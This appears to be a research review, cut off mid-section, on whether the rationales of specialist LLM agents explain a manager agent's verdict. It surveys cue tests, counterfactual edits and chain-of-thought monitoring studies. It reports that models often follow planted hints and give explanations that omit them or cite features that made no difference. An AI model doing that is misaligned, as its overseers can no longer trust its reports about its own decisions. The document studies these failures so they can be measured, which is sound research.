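# Do the rationales of specialist LLM agents explain the verdict of the manager agent that combines them?

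## How specialist and manager agents reach a verdict, and what would count as explaining it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text piece by piece, each piece depending on what came before. To judge a complicated case, such as whether an email is a fraud or a news claim is true, developers often divide the work among several LLM calls. They call each one an agent and give it a role through its instructions. In one common arrangement, several specialist agents each examine one body of evidence and write a conclusion with reasons, and a manager agent combines what they wrote into a single decision. Developers often offer the text the agents write as the explanation of the decision. It may be, but text can persuade a reader or describe the evidence accurately even if it had nothing to do with how the system reached the decision.

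### From evidence to verdict

The developer divides the case into evidence views, the parts that each specialist will get. For an email, these might be the body text, the links, and the headers (the technical lines that record the sender, the reply address and the route the email took). Each specialist examines one view and returns a message, typically with three fields: a label, the specialist's own conclusion; a confidence, usually a number between 0 and 1; and a rationale, the reasons for the label in ordinary language. The manager reads these messages and gives the verdict, the final decision on the case. Many systems also print a manager's explanation, a text meant to explain the verdict.

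Here is an invented case. An accounts clerk gets an email in the name of a paper supplier, and the system has to decide whether it is phishing, a fraud in which the sender poses as someone the victim trusts. Three specialists return these messages:

| Specialist | What it sees | Label | Confidence | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A notice that the supplier's bank details have changed, with a request to pay by 5 p.m. today | phishing | 0.85 | The deadline is very short |
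| Link | A web address that contains the supplier's name | legitimate | 0.80 | The address matches the supplier and has no odd characters |
| Header | A sender at the supplier's domain, with replies going to a webmail account | phishing | 0.70 | Replies would not reach the supplier |

The manager's verdict is phishing. Its explanation mentions the deadline and the reply address.

How much these texts could explain depends on whether the manager also receives the raw evidence. In *PhishDebate* (Li, Manickam and colleagues, 2025), a system for detecting phishing websites, four specialists examine a page's address, code, wording and use of brand names, and the final judge receives the history of their debate but not the page itself. *Structured Reasoning Agentic Framework for Interpretable Critical View of Safety Assessment* (Xu, Luo and Chen, 2026) describes a similar restriction in a system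 that judges from surgical images whether the anatomy is clear enough for a gallbladder removal to go ahead. Its manager receives only a list of yes-or-no judgements, each with a confidence and a short explanation.

In other designs, the manager can base its verdict on evidence besides the specialists' opinions. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Adaptive Worker Allocation for Stance Detection* (Sabbaghan, Zareian Jahromi and Caragea, 2026), several workers read the same tweet from different angles and write reasons without giving a label, and the manager reads both the reasons and the tweet. In *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (Trinh, Nguyen and Hy, 2025), the last agent works from passages that another agent retrieved, so it has hardly any specialist opinion to weigh. A manager that can read the email may agree with the text specialist about the deadline because it noticed the same line itself,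 without having learned anything from the specialist.

It also matters whether an LLM or a fixed rule combines the specialists' outputs. A fixed rule's result depends only on the quantities in its formula, but any word in an LLM's input might change its output, including words that nobody meant to affect it.

### A phishing detector whose verdict ignores the reasons

Xue, Spero and colleagues (2025), in *MultiPhishGuard*, describe a system very close to the invented one. Three specialists, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, examine an email's text, its links and its metadata (the headers). Each returns a verdict of its own, a confidence and its reasons. The system then computes a phishing score

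y = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

where each p is one specialist's estimate of the probability of phishing and each w is the weight that specialist gets. The weights add up to 1 and vary from email to email. A separate module sets them, which Xue and colleagues trained by Proximal Policy Optimization, a reinforcement-learning method: the module tries out weightings, earns a reward when the final classification is correct, and shifts in small steps towards the weightings that did well.

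The rationales do not appear in the formula, but they could still affect the verdict if the module used them to set the weights. The method section lists the module's inputs as the number of links, key phishing words in the text, the reputation of the sender's domain, the results of sender authentication, and the specialists' confidences. A caption in the paper more loosely gives the specialists' "outputs", rationales included, as inputs, but the paper describes no step that would turn the rationales into something the module could use. Writing out reasons might also change a specialist's own label. The prompts rule this out, or nearly so, because they ask for the verdict first, then the confidence, then the reasons. An LLM generates text from left to right, so if it keeps to that order, it has already written the label and the confidence before it writes the reasons.

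So in this system the rationales cannot cause the verdict. Xue and colleagues' ablations (experiments that remove a component and run the system again) fit this. Removing the link specialist raised the share of legitimate emails wrongly flagged from 2.73% to 11.33%. Removing the agent that turns the three rationales into one plain-language explanation lowered only the readability scores, and the emails were still classified correctly. Xue and colleagues write that this agent "does not directly influence detection accuracy".

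Suppose the specialists give the invented email phishing probabilities of 0.85 for the text, 0.20 for the link and 0.70 for the headers, and the system flags any email with a weighted score above 0.5. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the score is 0.675 and the system flags the email. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.43 and the system lets it through. The three rationales are word for word the same in both cases. According to its prompt, the agent that writes the explanation works from the specialists' explanations, and the prompt doesn't mention the weights. The agent could write a fluent paragraph about the deadline or the harmless link, but it could not know that the link specialist had 60% of the weight in the second case.

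Xue and colleagues evaluated their explanations by measuring fluency, coherence and reading ease, and by comparing them with a cybersecurity expert's written analyses of a subset of the phishing emails. The cosine similarity (a measure of closeness in meaning, at most 1) was 0.82. This is decent evidence that the explanations resemble what an expert would say about an email, but it doesn't show what the formula did with that email. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets contain no true explanations to compare against.

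### Convincing, supported by the evidence, and true of the decision

The standard terms for this distinction are plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and regard an explanation with high plausibility and low faithfulness as possibly the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real basis for the prediction.

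An explanation can be useful without being at all faithful to how the model decided. In a hypothetical example from Jacovi and Goldberg, a tool highlights the words on which a model supposedly relied. In fact, it highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People who use the tool will do better at their task, since sensible-looking highlights go with right answers, yet each highlight is a false claim about how the model decided. Neither users' success nor experts' approval can therefore measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality at all, because people who could already see how the model worked would not need the explanation.

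They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so there will always be some input on which it misleads. It makes more sense to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which kinds of case.

A third property, groundedness, is whether the evidence supports the claims in a text. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a paper on LLMs as evaluators, defines it as how well the cited background information supports a response. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) applies it to single reasoning steps and distinguishes it from validity, which concerns whether a step contains errors or follows from the steps before it. Every sentence in a rationale can therefore be grounded even if the conclusion does not follow from the earlier steps.

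A rationale can be plausible, grounded or faithful without having either of the other two properties. Suppose the text specialist chooses its label because of the deadline in the email, but writes that the email misspells the supplier's name, which it doesn't. This rationale is plausible, since fraudsters do misspell names, but it is neither grounded nor faithful. If the link specialist justifies its label by correctly stating the number of characters in the web address, the rationale is grounded, but it would convince nobody and isn't faithful if the number played no part in the label. If the header specialist misreads the date field, labels the email phishing because it seems to be from 1970, and says so, the rationale is faithful because it accurately reports why the specialist chose the label. But it is neither grounded nor plausible, because the evidence contradicts it and any reader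 would find it absurd.

The gap between groundedness and faithfulness also occurs in practice. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) examines systems that answer questions from retrieved documents and cite them. It distinguishes a correct citation, where the document supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the model actually relied on the document. A model can answer from its training and then cite a document that happens to agree, which the paper calls post-rationalization. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness. Someone who checks a post-rationalized citation will find that the document supports the answer and may wrongly conclude that the model used it to produce the answer.

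Rationales can be compared with chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that an LLM writes before it answers. The order matters because an answer can depend on text written before it but not on text written after it. However, the order does not settle whether the text is faithful. An answer may not depend on the reasoning that came before it. A rationale written after the label may still identify what produced the label, as in the case of the misread date.

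### Three questions about one verdict

With several agents in a row there are several places where an explanation can fail, and it helps to ask about them separately.

- The specialist question: does a specialist's rationale state what produced its label?
- The message question: does the manager's verdict depend on what the rationales say?
- The manager question: does the manager's explanation name what moved its verdict?

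The specialist question and the manager question are both about faithfulness. The message question is about influence, and a false text can influence a reader as well as a true one. Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, build their study on this point. They treat a rationale as a message that one role sends to another, and make no assumption that it traces the sender's hidden reasoning; in their experiments false rationales did sway the agent that received them. (Their vocabulary can mislead. They call a rationale faithful when it agrees with the evidence, which is groundedness in the sense above. In an audit of 100 rationales that they had not tampered with, they found 11 that failed this test, so ungrounded messages turn up in ordinary operation too.)

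No answer to one of the questions fixes the answer to another. Four versions of the invented email are enough to show it, taking the text specialist's rationale as the one at issue:

| What happens | Specialist question | Message question | Manager question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deadline produced the text specialist's label, and its rationale mentions the deadline. The manager merely counts labels, two to one, and then writes that the deadline convinced it. | yes | no | no |
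| The text specialist labels the email on other grounds and then cites the deadline. The manager counts labels and writes that it followed the majority. | no | no | yes |
| The deadline produced the label, and the rationale mentions it. The remark sways the manager, which credits the reply address instead. | yes | yes | no |
| The text specialist labels the email on other grounds and then cites the deadline. The remark sways the manager, which writes that the deadline convinced it. | no | yes | yes |

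The last row is the most likely to cause confusion. Suppose the text specialist labels the email "phishing" because the supplier's name resembles names in fraud reports from the model's training data. The specialist must then fill in the field for reasons, and it cites the deadline because people often mention deadlines when they describe phishing emails. The manager cannot see the email. It would have sided with the link specialist if it had received only the labels and confidences, but the remark about the deadline makes it side with the text specialist.

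Removing the text specialist's remark about the deadline changes the manager's verdict, so the deadline was the reason for the verdict at the manager's step. It was not the reason the specialist labelled the email phishing. The specialist's rationale is therefore a made-up explanation of the label, even though it is a real cause of the verdict. Someone who misses this difference might wrongly expect the same email without a deadline to get through. The specialist would still label it phishing, give some other reason, and perhaps persuade the manager with that.

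Li and colleagues ask their specialists for a claim, a confidence and evidence, in that order, and an LLM judge then considers all three. Nothing in this design prevents invented reasons from swaying the judge, though this does not show that they do. In MultiPhishGuard, an invented reason could mislead the person who reads the explanation but could not affect the verdict.

Better accuracy does not answer the message question either. On tweets about COVID-19, Sabbaghan and colleagues compared workers who only voted on a label with workers who also wrote reasons. With Google's Gemini as the model, macro-F1 (a score out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms, averaged over the classes) rose from 78.95 with votes alone to 85.27 with reasons. They interpret this as the manager benefiting from seeing richer explanations. But the gain appeared before they added any explicit reasoning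 by the manager. Adding it lowered Gemini's score slightly, to 85.00, and raised the other two models' scores by only one or two points. The workers may just have voted better because they wrote out their reasons. Writing reasons would then be useful, but it would still be unclear whether anyone downstream needs to read them.

### The argument from the complete log

Developers tend to claim that the system as a whole is transparent because each stage leaves a written record. They seldom claim outright that every rationale is faithful. Li and colleagues say the step-by-step trace of their debate provides "transparent justifications" that help an analyst's review. Xu and colleagues promise that clinicians can trace every aspect of the final decision back to observations they can inspect. *TRUST Agents* (2026), a system for detecting fake news, has an LLM compare a claim with one passage at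 a time and write a label, a confidence and key points for each. The paper presents this as a replacement for "a single hidden inference". Trinh and colleagues say that their final agent's explanations, which refer to specific evidence, ensure transparency. None of them sets out the reasoning in full, but it seems to need something like the following.

1. The log contains every message, and the manager had nothing else to go on.
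2. Each rationale states what produced its specialist's label. (Specialist question.)
3. The verdict depends on what the rationales say. (Message question.)
4. The manager's explanation names what moved the verdict. (Manager question.)
5. So whoever reads the log knows why the system reached its verdict.

Premise 1 depends on how the system is built, not on any of the three questions, and one can check it by looking at what the manager's prompt contains. It holds for Li and colleagues' judge. It fails for a manager that also reads the tweet, unless the log includes the tweet, and it fails for MultiPhishGuard unless the log includes the weights and the email features behind them. Where the premise holds, whatever influenced the manager must be in the log, apart from the model's own tendencies and any randomness in its sampling, and this gives the argument much of its appeal. But a log can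 contain the cause of a verdict without identifying it. The log of the invented email contains three labels, three confidences and three rationales, and reading them more carefully will not reveal which ones the manager used.

Li and colleagues' worked example illustrates the difficulty. The page is a hosting company's bland error message at an address that contains "wells" twice. In the first round, the wording specialist labels the page not phishing with confidence 0.99, and the vote splits two against two. In the second round, after seeing the other specialists' responses, the wording specialist switches to phishing with confidence 0.85, giving as its reason that the address and brand cues outweigh the harmless text. The record is complete, but it doesn't establish what changed the label. It may have been the argument about the address, merely seeing that two colleagues had labelled the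 page phishing, or the request to look again. The only evidence in the log for the first explanation is the specialist's own rationale, which again raises the question of whether a specialist's rationale explains its label.

Without premise 2, the log may explain how the manager got from the messages to the verdict, but not how the specialists got from the email to the messages. Without premise 3, the labels and numbers explain the verdict and the rationales add nothing, as in MultiPhishGuard.

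Premise 4 has the weakest support in these systems, because the usual evidence for it doesn't test it. Xu and colleagues had a surgeon score 30 samples of their manager's reasoning for clinical reasonableness, credibility and clarity. The scores were high, mostly 4 or 5 out of 5 for reasonableness, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard they measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. Xu and colleagues also trained the manager on model rationales that another LLM had written after being given the correct verdict, so the manager learned from examples of how to justify a known answer. It may still reason faithfully, but the training did not select for that. Premise 4 is also the easiest premise for an investigator to do without, since anyone who can rerun the manager with one message changed can find out what affects its verdict without relying on its own account.

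Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating a model's supposed interpretability by design as "a claim until proven otherwise", and this advice applies to the whole argument. A complete log is still useful because a reviewer can compare each rationale with its evidence view and catch ungrounded ones, such as a rationale that cites a misspelling that is not in the email.

Because agents share only messages, an investigator can read and edit everything that passes between them. This is not possible with a single LLM, which can still draw on the question and its own internal processing after writing a chain of thought, so the written steps are only one of the routes by which it may have reached its answer. If the manager cannot see the raw evidence, the messages are its only source of information about the email. The investigator can delete a rationale while keeping its label, or substitute a different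 rationale, and see whether the verdict changes. The processing inside each agent remains hidden. Editing the text specialist's message can show that its remark about the deadline influenced the manager, but the investigator would have to alter the email itself to learn whether the deadline influenced the specialist.

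## Whether a model's explanation mentions what changed its answer

An investigator can test whether the deadline affected the text specialist's label by removing the deadline from the email and running the specialist again. If the label changes, the deadline mattered, and the investigator can check whether the original rationale mentioned it. Researchers have mostly studied rationales that omit such influences in single models that answer exam questions. A rationale can also give reasons that made no difference, but detecting that takes other experiments, such as editing the reasoning text.

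### The cue test

It is hard to check an explanation for omissions without knowing what moved the answer. The cue test gets round this by planting the cause:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue added, for example a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B, where B is not what the model answered before.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moves to B.
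4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the cue.

The result is the acknowledgement rate:

acknowledgement rate = (cases where the answer moved to the cue and the explanation mentions it) / (cases where the answer moved to the cue)

Many papers call this the faithfulness rate, but an explanation can mention the cue and still be wrong about everything else.

Suppose the text specialist labels 200 emails phishing. The investigator adds the line "Our security team has already cleared this message" to each email, and 40 labels change to legitimate. Ten of the rationales for those 40 labels mention the clearance, so the acknowledgement rate is 10/40, or 25%. This is separate from the rate at which the cue changes labels, which is 40/200, or 20%.

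Some of the 40 labels might have changed anyway, because an LLM can give different answers to the same input. Suppose the noise floor is 8 of the 200 labels, meaning that 8 change to legitimate when the investigator reruns the original emails. About 8 of the 40 changes may then have had nothing to do with the cue, in which case their rationales were right not to mention it. Without those 8 changes, the rate of mentioning the cue would be 10/32, or 31%.

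*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the test to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). Turpin and colleagues took BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and added features such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured, or worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. These features shifted the models' answers, but the explanations never mentioned them. A forum post, *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, points out that the argument relies on comparing similar cases. If adding a feature changes the answers and none of the explanations mentions it, the explanations can't be the full account of how the model got from question to answer.

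### How often models mention the cue

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. It used six kinds of cue and exam-style questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. According to Young, when a cue changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

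Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions from the same two collections. The cue always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer suggested by a cue that Young had added as text. Young used two methods to decide whether the chain of thought acknowledged the cue. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 read the reasoning and judged whether it depended on the cue. The other searched the reasoning for words that could refer to the cue, such as "professor", and sent it to a panel of three LLM judges only if it found none.

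| Cue | Cases where the answer moved | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A metadata tag contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
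| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

How often models mention the professor cue depends heavily on what counts as a mention. Nearly all the chains of thought contained words that pointed to the professor, but the judge found that the reasoning relied on the professor's view in only about half. A model can note what the professor believes and then argue for the same answer on other grounds, which suggests that the professor's view made no difference even though the rerun showed that it did.

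Even with a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, the rate at which explanations mentioned the cue ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and from 13.9% to 98.1% across individual combinations of model and cue. Model size explained almost none of this variation.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test against 39% in Chen and colleagues'. Young suggests that more explicit cues, updates to the model and a more lenient judge may all have contributed. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers some independent support for the last explanation. Redwood reran the test on thirty models and also could not reproduce the original R1 figures. When Claude 3 Opus (2024) judged R1's reasoning, the result came close to the published 39%, but the newer Claude Opus 4.8 found far more acknowledgement of the hints in the same transcripts.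 In one transcript, R1 applies a rule of contract law to reach answer B and then adds that the metadata also gives B, "so that confirms". The two judges disagreed about whether R1 had relied on the metadata, and reading the transcript probably cannot settle the question.

Redwood Research mainly wanted to check Anthropic's claim, made in its reports on several 2025 models, that such tests were no longer informative because the models seldom followed the cues. All thirty models Redwood tested still followed cues, including some released in 2026, although the newer Claude models followed them less than the older ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong cues comparatively often and rarely mentioned them. But only a summary of these models' reasoning is available, and it may have left out mentions that were in the full reasoning.

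All thirty models also acknowledged wrong cues more often than right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap is an artefact, because the experiment gives right cues only on questions the model first got wrong, and the model may solve the question itself on the second attempt. Excluding questions that the model solved without help at least once in five tries reduced the median gap to 19 points. Most models had few questions left after this exclusion, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the gap is real, tests that use only wrong cues, such as Young's, will overstate how often models acknowledge cues that lead them to the right answer.

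OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well the model's chain of thought can be monitored (quoted in The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, 2026).

Where a specialist agent mentions the cue also matters, because a manager that receives only a label, a confidence and a rationale never sees any reasoning trace the specialist wrote first. Using a rough keyword count, Young found the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answer texts. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) similarly reports that in 55.4% of 10,506 cases, the trace mentioned the cue but the answer text did not.

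Young interprets the gap as suppression, but an answer text may omit the cue just because it is short. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and Young describes no request to justify it. A specialist has to give reasons, so it might mention more. But a cue in the trace can still be missing from the text the model passes on, and a manager would have no way to detect the omission.

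### Changing a real feature of the case

Evidence views normally contain facts about the case rather than planted cues that tell the model what to answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) tests which facts matter by editing features the case already has. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 compares a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 runs it prefers the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cite age, skills and character but never gender. When Matton and colleagues swap only the genders, the model prefers the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time.

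They have a second LLM list the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages or a patient's blood pressure, and write versions of the question that each change or remove one concept. They then compute two quantities for each concept.

The causal effect is the average, over the edited versions, of

D(answers to the edited question ‖ answers to the original question)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the edit changes nothing. The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations, across the original and edited questions, that present the concept as having influenced the answer. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between these two quantities across its concepts. The score is high if the explanations keep citing what matters and seldom cite what doesn't, so it penalizes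 irrelevant reasons as well as omissions.

Suppose the text specialist answers "phishing" for the invented email in 90% of runs. Removing the deadline lowers this to 88%, a causal effect of about 0.002. Removing the notice about new bank details instead lowers it to 30%, an effect of about 1.03. If 95% of the rationales cite the deadline and 10% cite the bank details, the rationales nearly always cite the wrong feature.

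Matton and colleagues found patterns like this on 30 questions from a social-bias test that Turpin and colleagues had adapted to elicit rationalizations from models. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help at a bake sale, one checking the oven temperature and the other asking for help with measurements, and the model must say who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined. Its explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. Without the information about wealth, GPT-4o frequently picked the man who asked for help. It had explained that it declined to choose because the description was ambiguous, but the edited version was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model decline when a question mentions social identity.

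On 30 questions from medical licensing exams, the scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One question describes a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice and is refusing food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but none of the explanations mentioned it. They all mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. A doctor reading those explanations would probably see nothing wrong, because vital signs are a sensible thing to cite.

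The scores are imprecise. With 30 questions per task, the 90% interval for GPT-4o's medical score runs from 0.05 to 0.65, so the ranking of the models may not be reliable. GPT-4o also wrote the edits and judged which concepts the explanations cited, and it sometimes made mistakes. The method can also fail when features occur together. If an email says both "by 5 p.m. today" and "urgent", removing either phrase may not change the answer because the other still conveys the urgency. A rationale that correctly cites the urgency would then look unfaithful. Still, this method is the closest that single-model research comes to altering an evidence view, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

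### Does leaving out the cue make an explanation unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that cue tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A model computes along many paths at once, and a readable explanation has to compress that computation, so the explanation may omit the cue even though everything it mentions contributed to the answer.

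They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where the chain of thought left out the cue in at least 80% of the cases in which the answer followed it. They then took chains of thought written with the cue present but not mentioning it, and attached them to the same questions without the cue. With the professor cue, the probability of the cued answer still went up for every model and task. The unacknowledged cue had shaped the reasoning, which then influenced the answer rather than only justifying a choice already made. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes one way this could happen, in which the cue adds a slight bias that builds up mostly unseen during the reasoning.

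Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought per question and estimated the chance that at least one mentions the cue. For Google's gemma-3-4b with the professor cue, that chance reached nearly 90% at 16 samples. They take this as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. This argument is weaker, because even if each sample independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be about 89% (1 − 0.87¹⁶). They reply that random mentions should produce similar growth for all cues, whereas the figure barely rose for metadata tags and for marks beside the suggested option. But a cue mentioned in one sample out of 200 would reach only about 8% after 16 samples, which also looks flat. In any case, a specialist sends the manager only one rationale, so the relevant figure is the chance of a mention in a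 single sample.

Another defence of written reasoning is that the cues models leave unmentioned are mainly ones they can use without effort. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) that when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that use. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found something similar in 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Some of their cues gave the answer directly. Others encoded it, for instance as the letter at position (X + D) mod 4, counting A as 0. With the simple cues, GPT-5.5 gave the suggested answer without mentioning the cue 38 percentage points more often than it gave that answer with no cue. With the encoded cues, this increase was no more than 5 points for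 any model, and models that followed such a cue usually wrote out the decoding. Dhoot and Hao point out that this doesn't establish that the models are honest about hard cues, because they may have failed to decode some of them.

These are good reasons not to infer from a missing cue that the rest of an explanation is made up, but they don't show that each rationale states what produced its specialist's label. The explanations in the nursing example may contain no false statements about either candidate, yet someone who relied on them would wrongly expect the same candidate to win after the genders were swapped. That prediction is wrong whether the explanation is called incomplete or unfaithful. Likewise, the result with the transplanted reasoning shows that the text carried the cue's influence, but someone reading the text still wouldn't know about the cue.

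How serious the omissions are depends on what people use the text for. A monitor that looks for signs of complicated misbehaviour can work despite many omissions, provided the important steps appear. Far fewer are acceptable when people offer the text as the explanation of a decision, which is common. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that build on chain of thought also treat it as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of the 42 medical AI papers.

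### A specialist that sees one evidence view

The procedure also works well for specialists. An evidence view is often short enough for an investigator to list its main features, change them one at a time, and compare how much each one affects the label with how often the rationale cites it. This can be done without running the rest of the pipeline. Omissions are also easier to define because each specialist sees only one view. If the header specialist doesn't mention the link, that doesn't count as an omission, because the specialist never saw the link and so the link cannot have influenced its label.

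Cues like the planted ones also occur outside experiments. A fraudster can write in an email that the message has passed a security check, much as the experimenters wrote that a professor favoured B. In a debate like PhishDebate's, another agent's label is a suggested answer. An investigator could take the wording specialist that switched to phishing, show it the other agents' labels without their arguments, and see whether it still switches and what reason it gives.

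None of the percentages in this literature applies directly to a specialist that gives its label first and its reasons afterwards, because they come mostly from exam questions with a few fixed options and from reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. The finding that models write out their use of difficult cues is little help here, because a model can notice a deadline without any written working. It may help more with a header specialist that has to compare several addresses step by step, but only if that working appears in the rationale.

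A specialist's rationale may also be only one sentence long, such as "The deadline is very short", and will then omit most of what influenced the label. It is fairer to test whether the feature it names is among those whose removal changes the label most than to mark it down for every feature it leaves out.

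## Whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes

Planted cues can show what a rationale leaves out, but they don't show whether the reasons it gives affected the answer. The text specialist might cite both the deadline and an impersonal greeting, even though it would have labelled the email phishing whatever the greeting was. To find reasons that had no effect, researchers have changed the reasoning, or the knowledge behind it, and checked whether the answer changed too.

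### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

An LLM writes from left to right, so only reasoning that comes before an answer can have influenced it. If a specialist gives its label before its rationale, an investigator can't learn anything about how it chose the label by deleting or rewriting the rationale.

Reasoning written before the answer may also have no influence on it, because the model may have settled on an answer from the question alone before it starts to write. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) call such reasoning post-hoc in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, even though it comes before the answer.

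An investigator could ask the text specialist to give its reasons before its label, and then test whether the reasons influence the label. But this change makes it a different specialist, so the results may not apply to the original one. Reasoning models also write a trace before any output in the required format. This trace can influence the label even when the rationale comes after the label and so cannot.

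### Four ways to edit the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model, trained as an assistant, on eight multiple-choice tasks. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, about four sentences on average, and then named the most likely answer. Between these two steps, the researchers edited the reasoning in one of four ways.

| Edit | Procedure | What the result would show |
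|---|---|---|
| Cutting it short | Keep only the first few sentences, or none | If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the missing sentences to reach it |
| Inserting a mistake | A second model puts an error into one sentence, and the first model continues from there | If the answer changes, the model isn't ignoring its reasoning |
| Paraphrasing | A second model, which can't see the question, rewords the opening sentences, and the first model continues | If accuracy drops, the exact wording carried information that a reader would miss |
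| Filler | Strings of dots replace all the reasoning | If accuracy improves as much as with real reasoning, the extra computing time explains the benefit |

In one algebra question, 30% of a fictional population own a TV, 24% of those own at least four, and the model has to say what percentage of the population own at least four. It correctly calculated 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model followed the altered reasoning and calculated 6%, even though the question still said 24%. The options did not include 6%, and the model chose 4.67%.

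For cutting and mistakes, Lanham and colleagues computed a score that is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where they made the edit. These are the results for five of the tasks:

| Task | Score for cutting | Score for mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
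| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The same model depended on its reasoning much more on some tasks than on others. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three school-science tasks. Dependence was also only weakly related to whether the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, the answers depended heavily on reasoning that improved accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag they depended to some extent on reasoning that lowered accuracy.

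Filler did not improve accuracy, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original. So the benefit of reasoning on these tasks probably came from the meaning of the sentences, not from extra computing time or information hidden in the wording.

Larger models depended less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, dependence fell as the models grew and as the sums got easier. This is probably because written reasoning adds little when a model can answer without it. A specialist built on a current model hardly needs written reasoning to notice a 5 p.m. deadline, so cutting its reasoning short may well leave the label unchanged.

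An unchanged label does not show that the reasons were false, because the email is still in the prompt and the specialist can get the deadline from there. Lanham and colleagues say that they had no independent way to observe how the model reasoned, and that each test is meant to rule out one kind of failure, not to prove faithfulness.

Zaman and Srivastava later applied a version of the filler test to models that had been misled by planted cues. They replaced the whole chain of thought with a single "..." and counted the reasoning as faithful if the answer changed. They were testing whether the answer depended on the reasoning, whereas Lanham and colleagues had used filler to see whether it improved accuracy. Zaman and Srivastava tested only reasoning that had failed the cue test by not mentioning the cue. Their models included reasoning models, and in some of the models, more than half of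 these chains of thought were faithful by their other measures. The cue stayed in the prompt during the filler test, so if the answer changed, the cue without the written reasoning had not been enough to produce the original answer.

### Making the model unlearn a step

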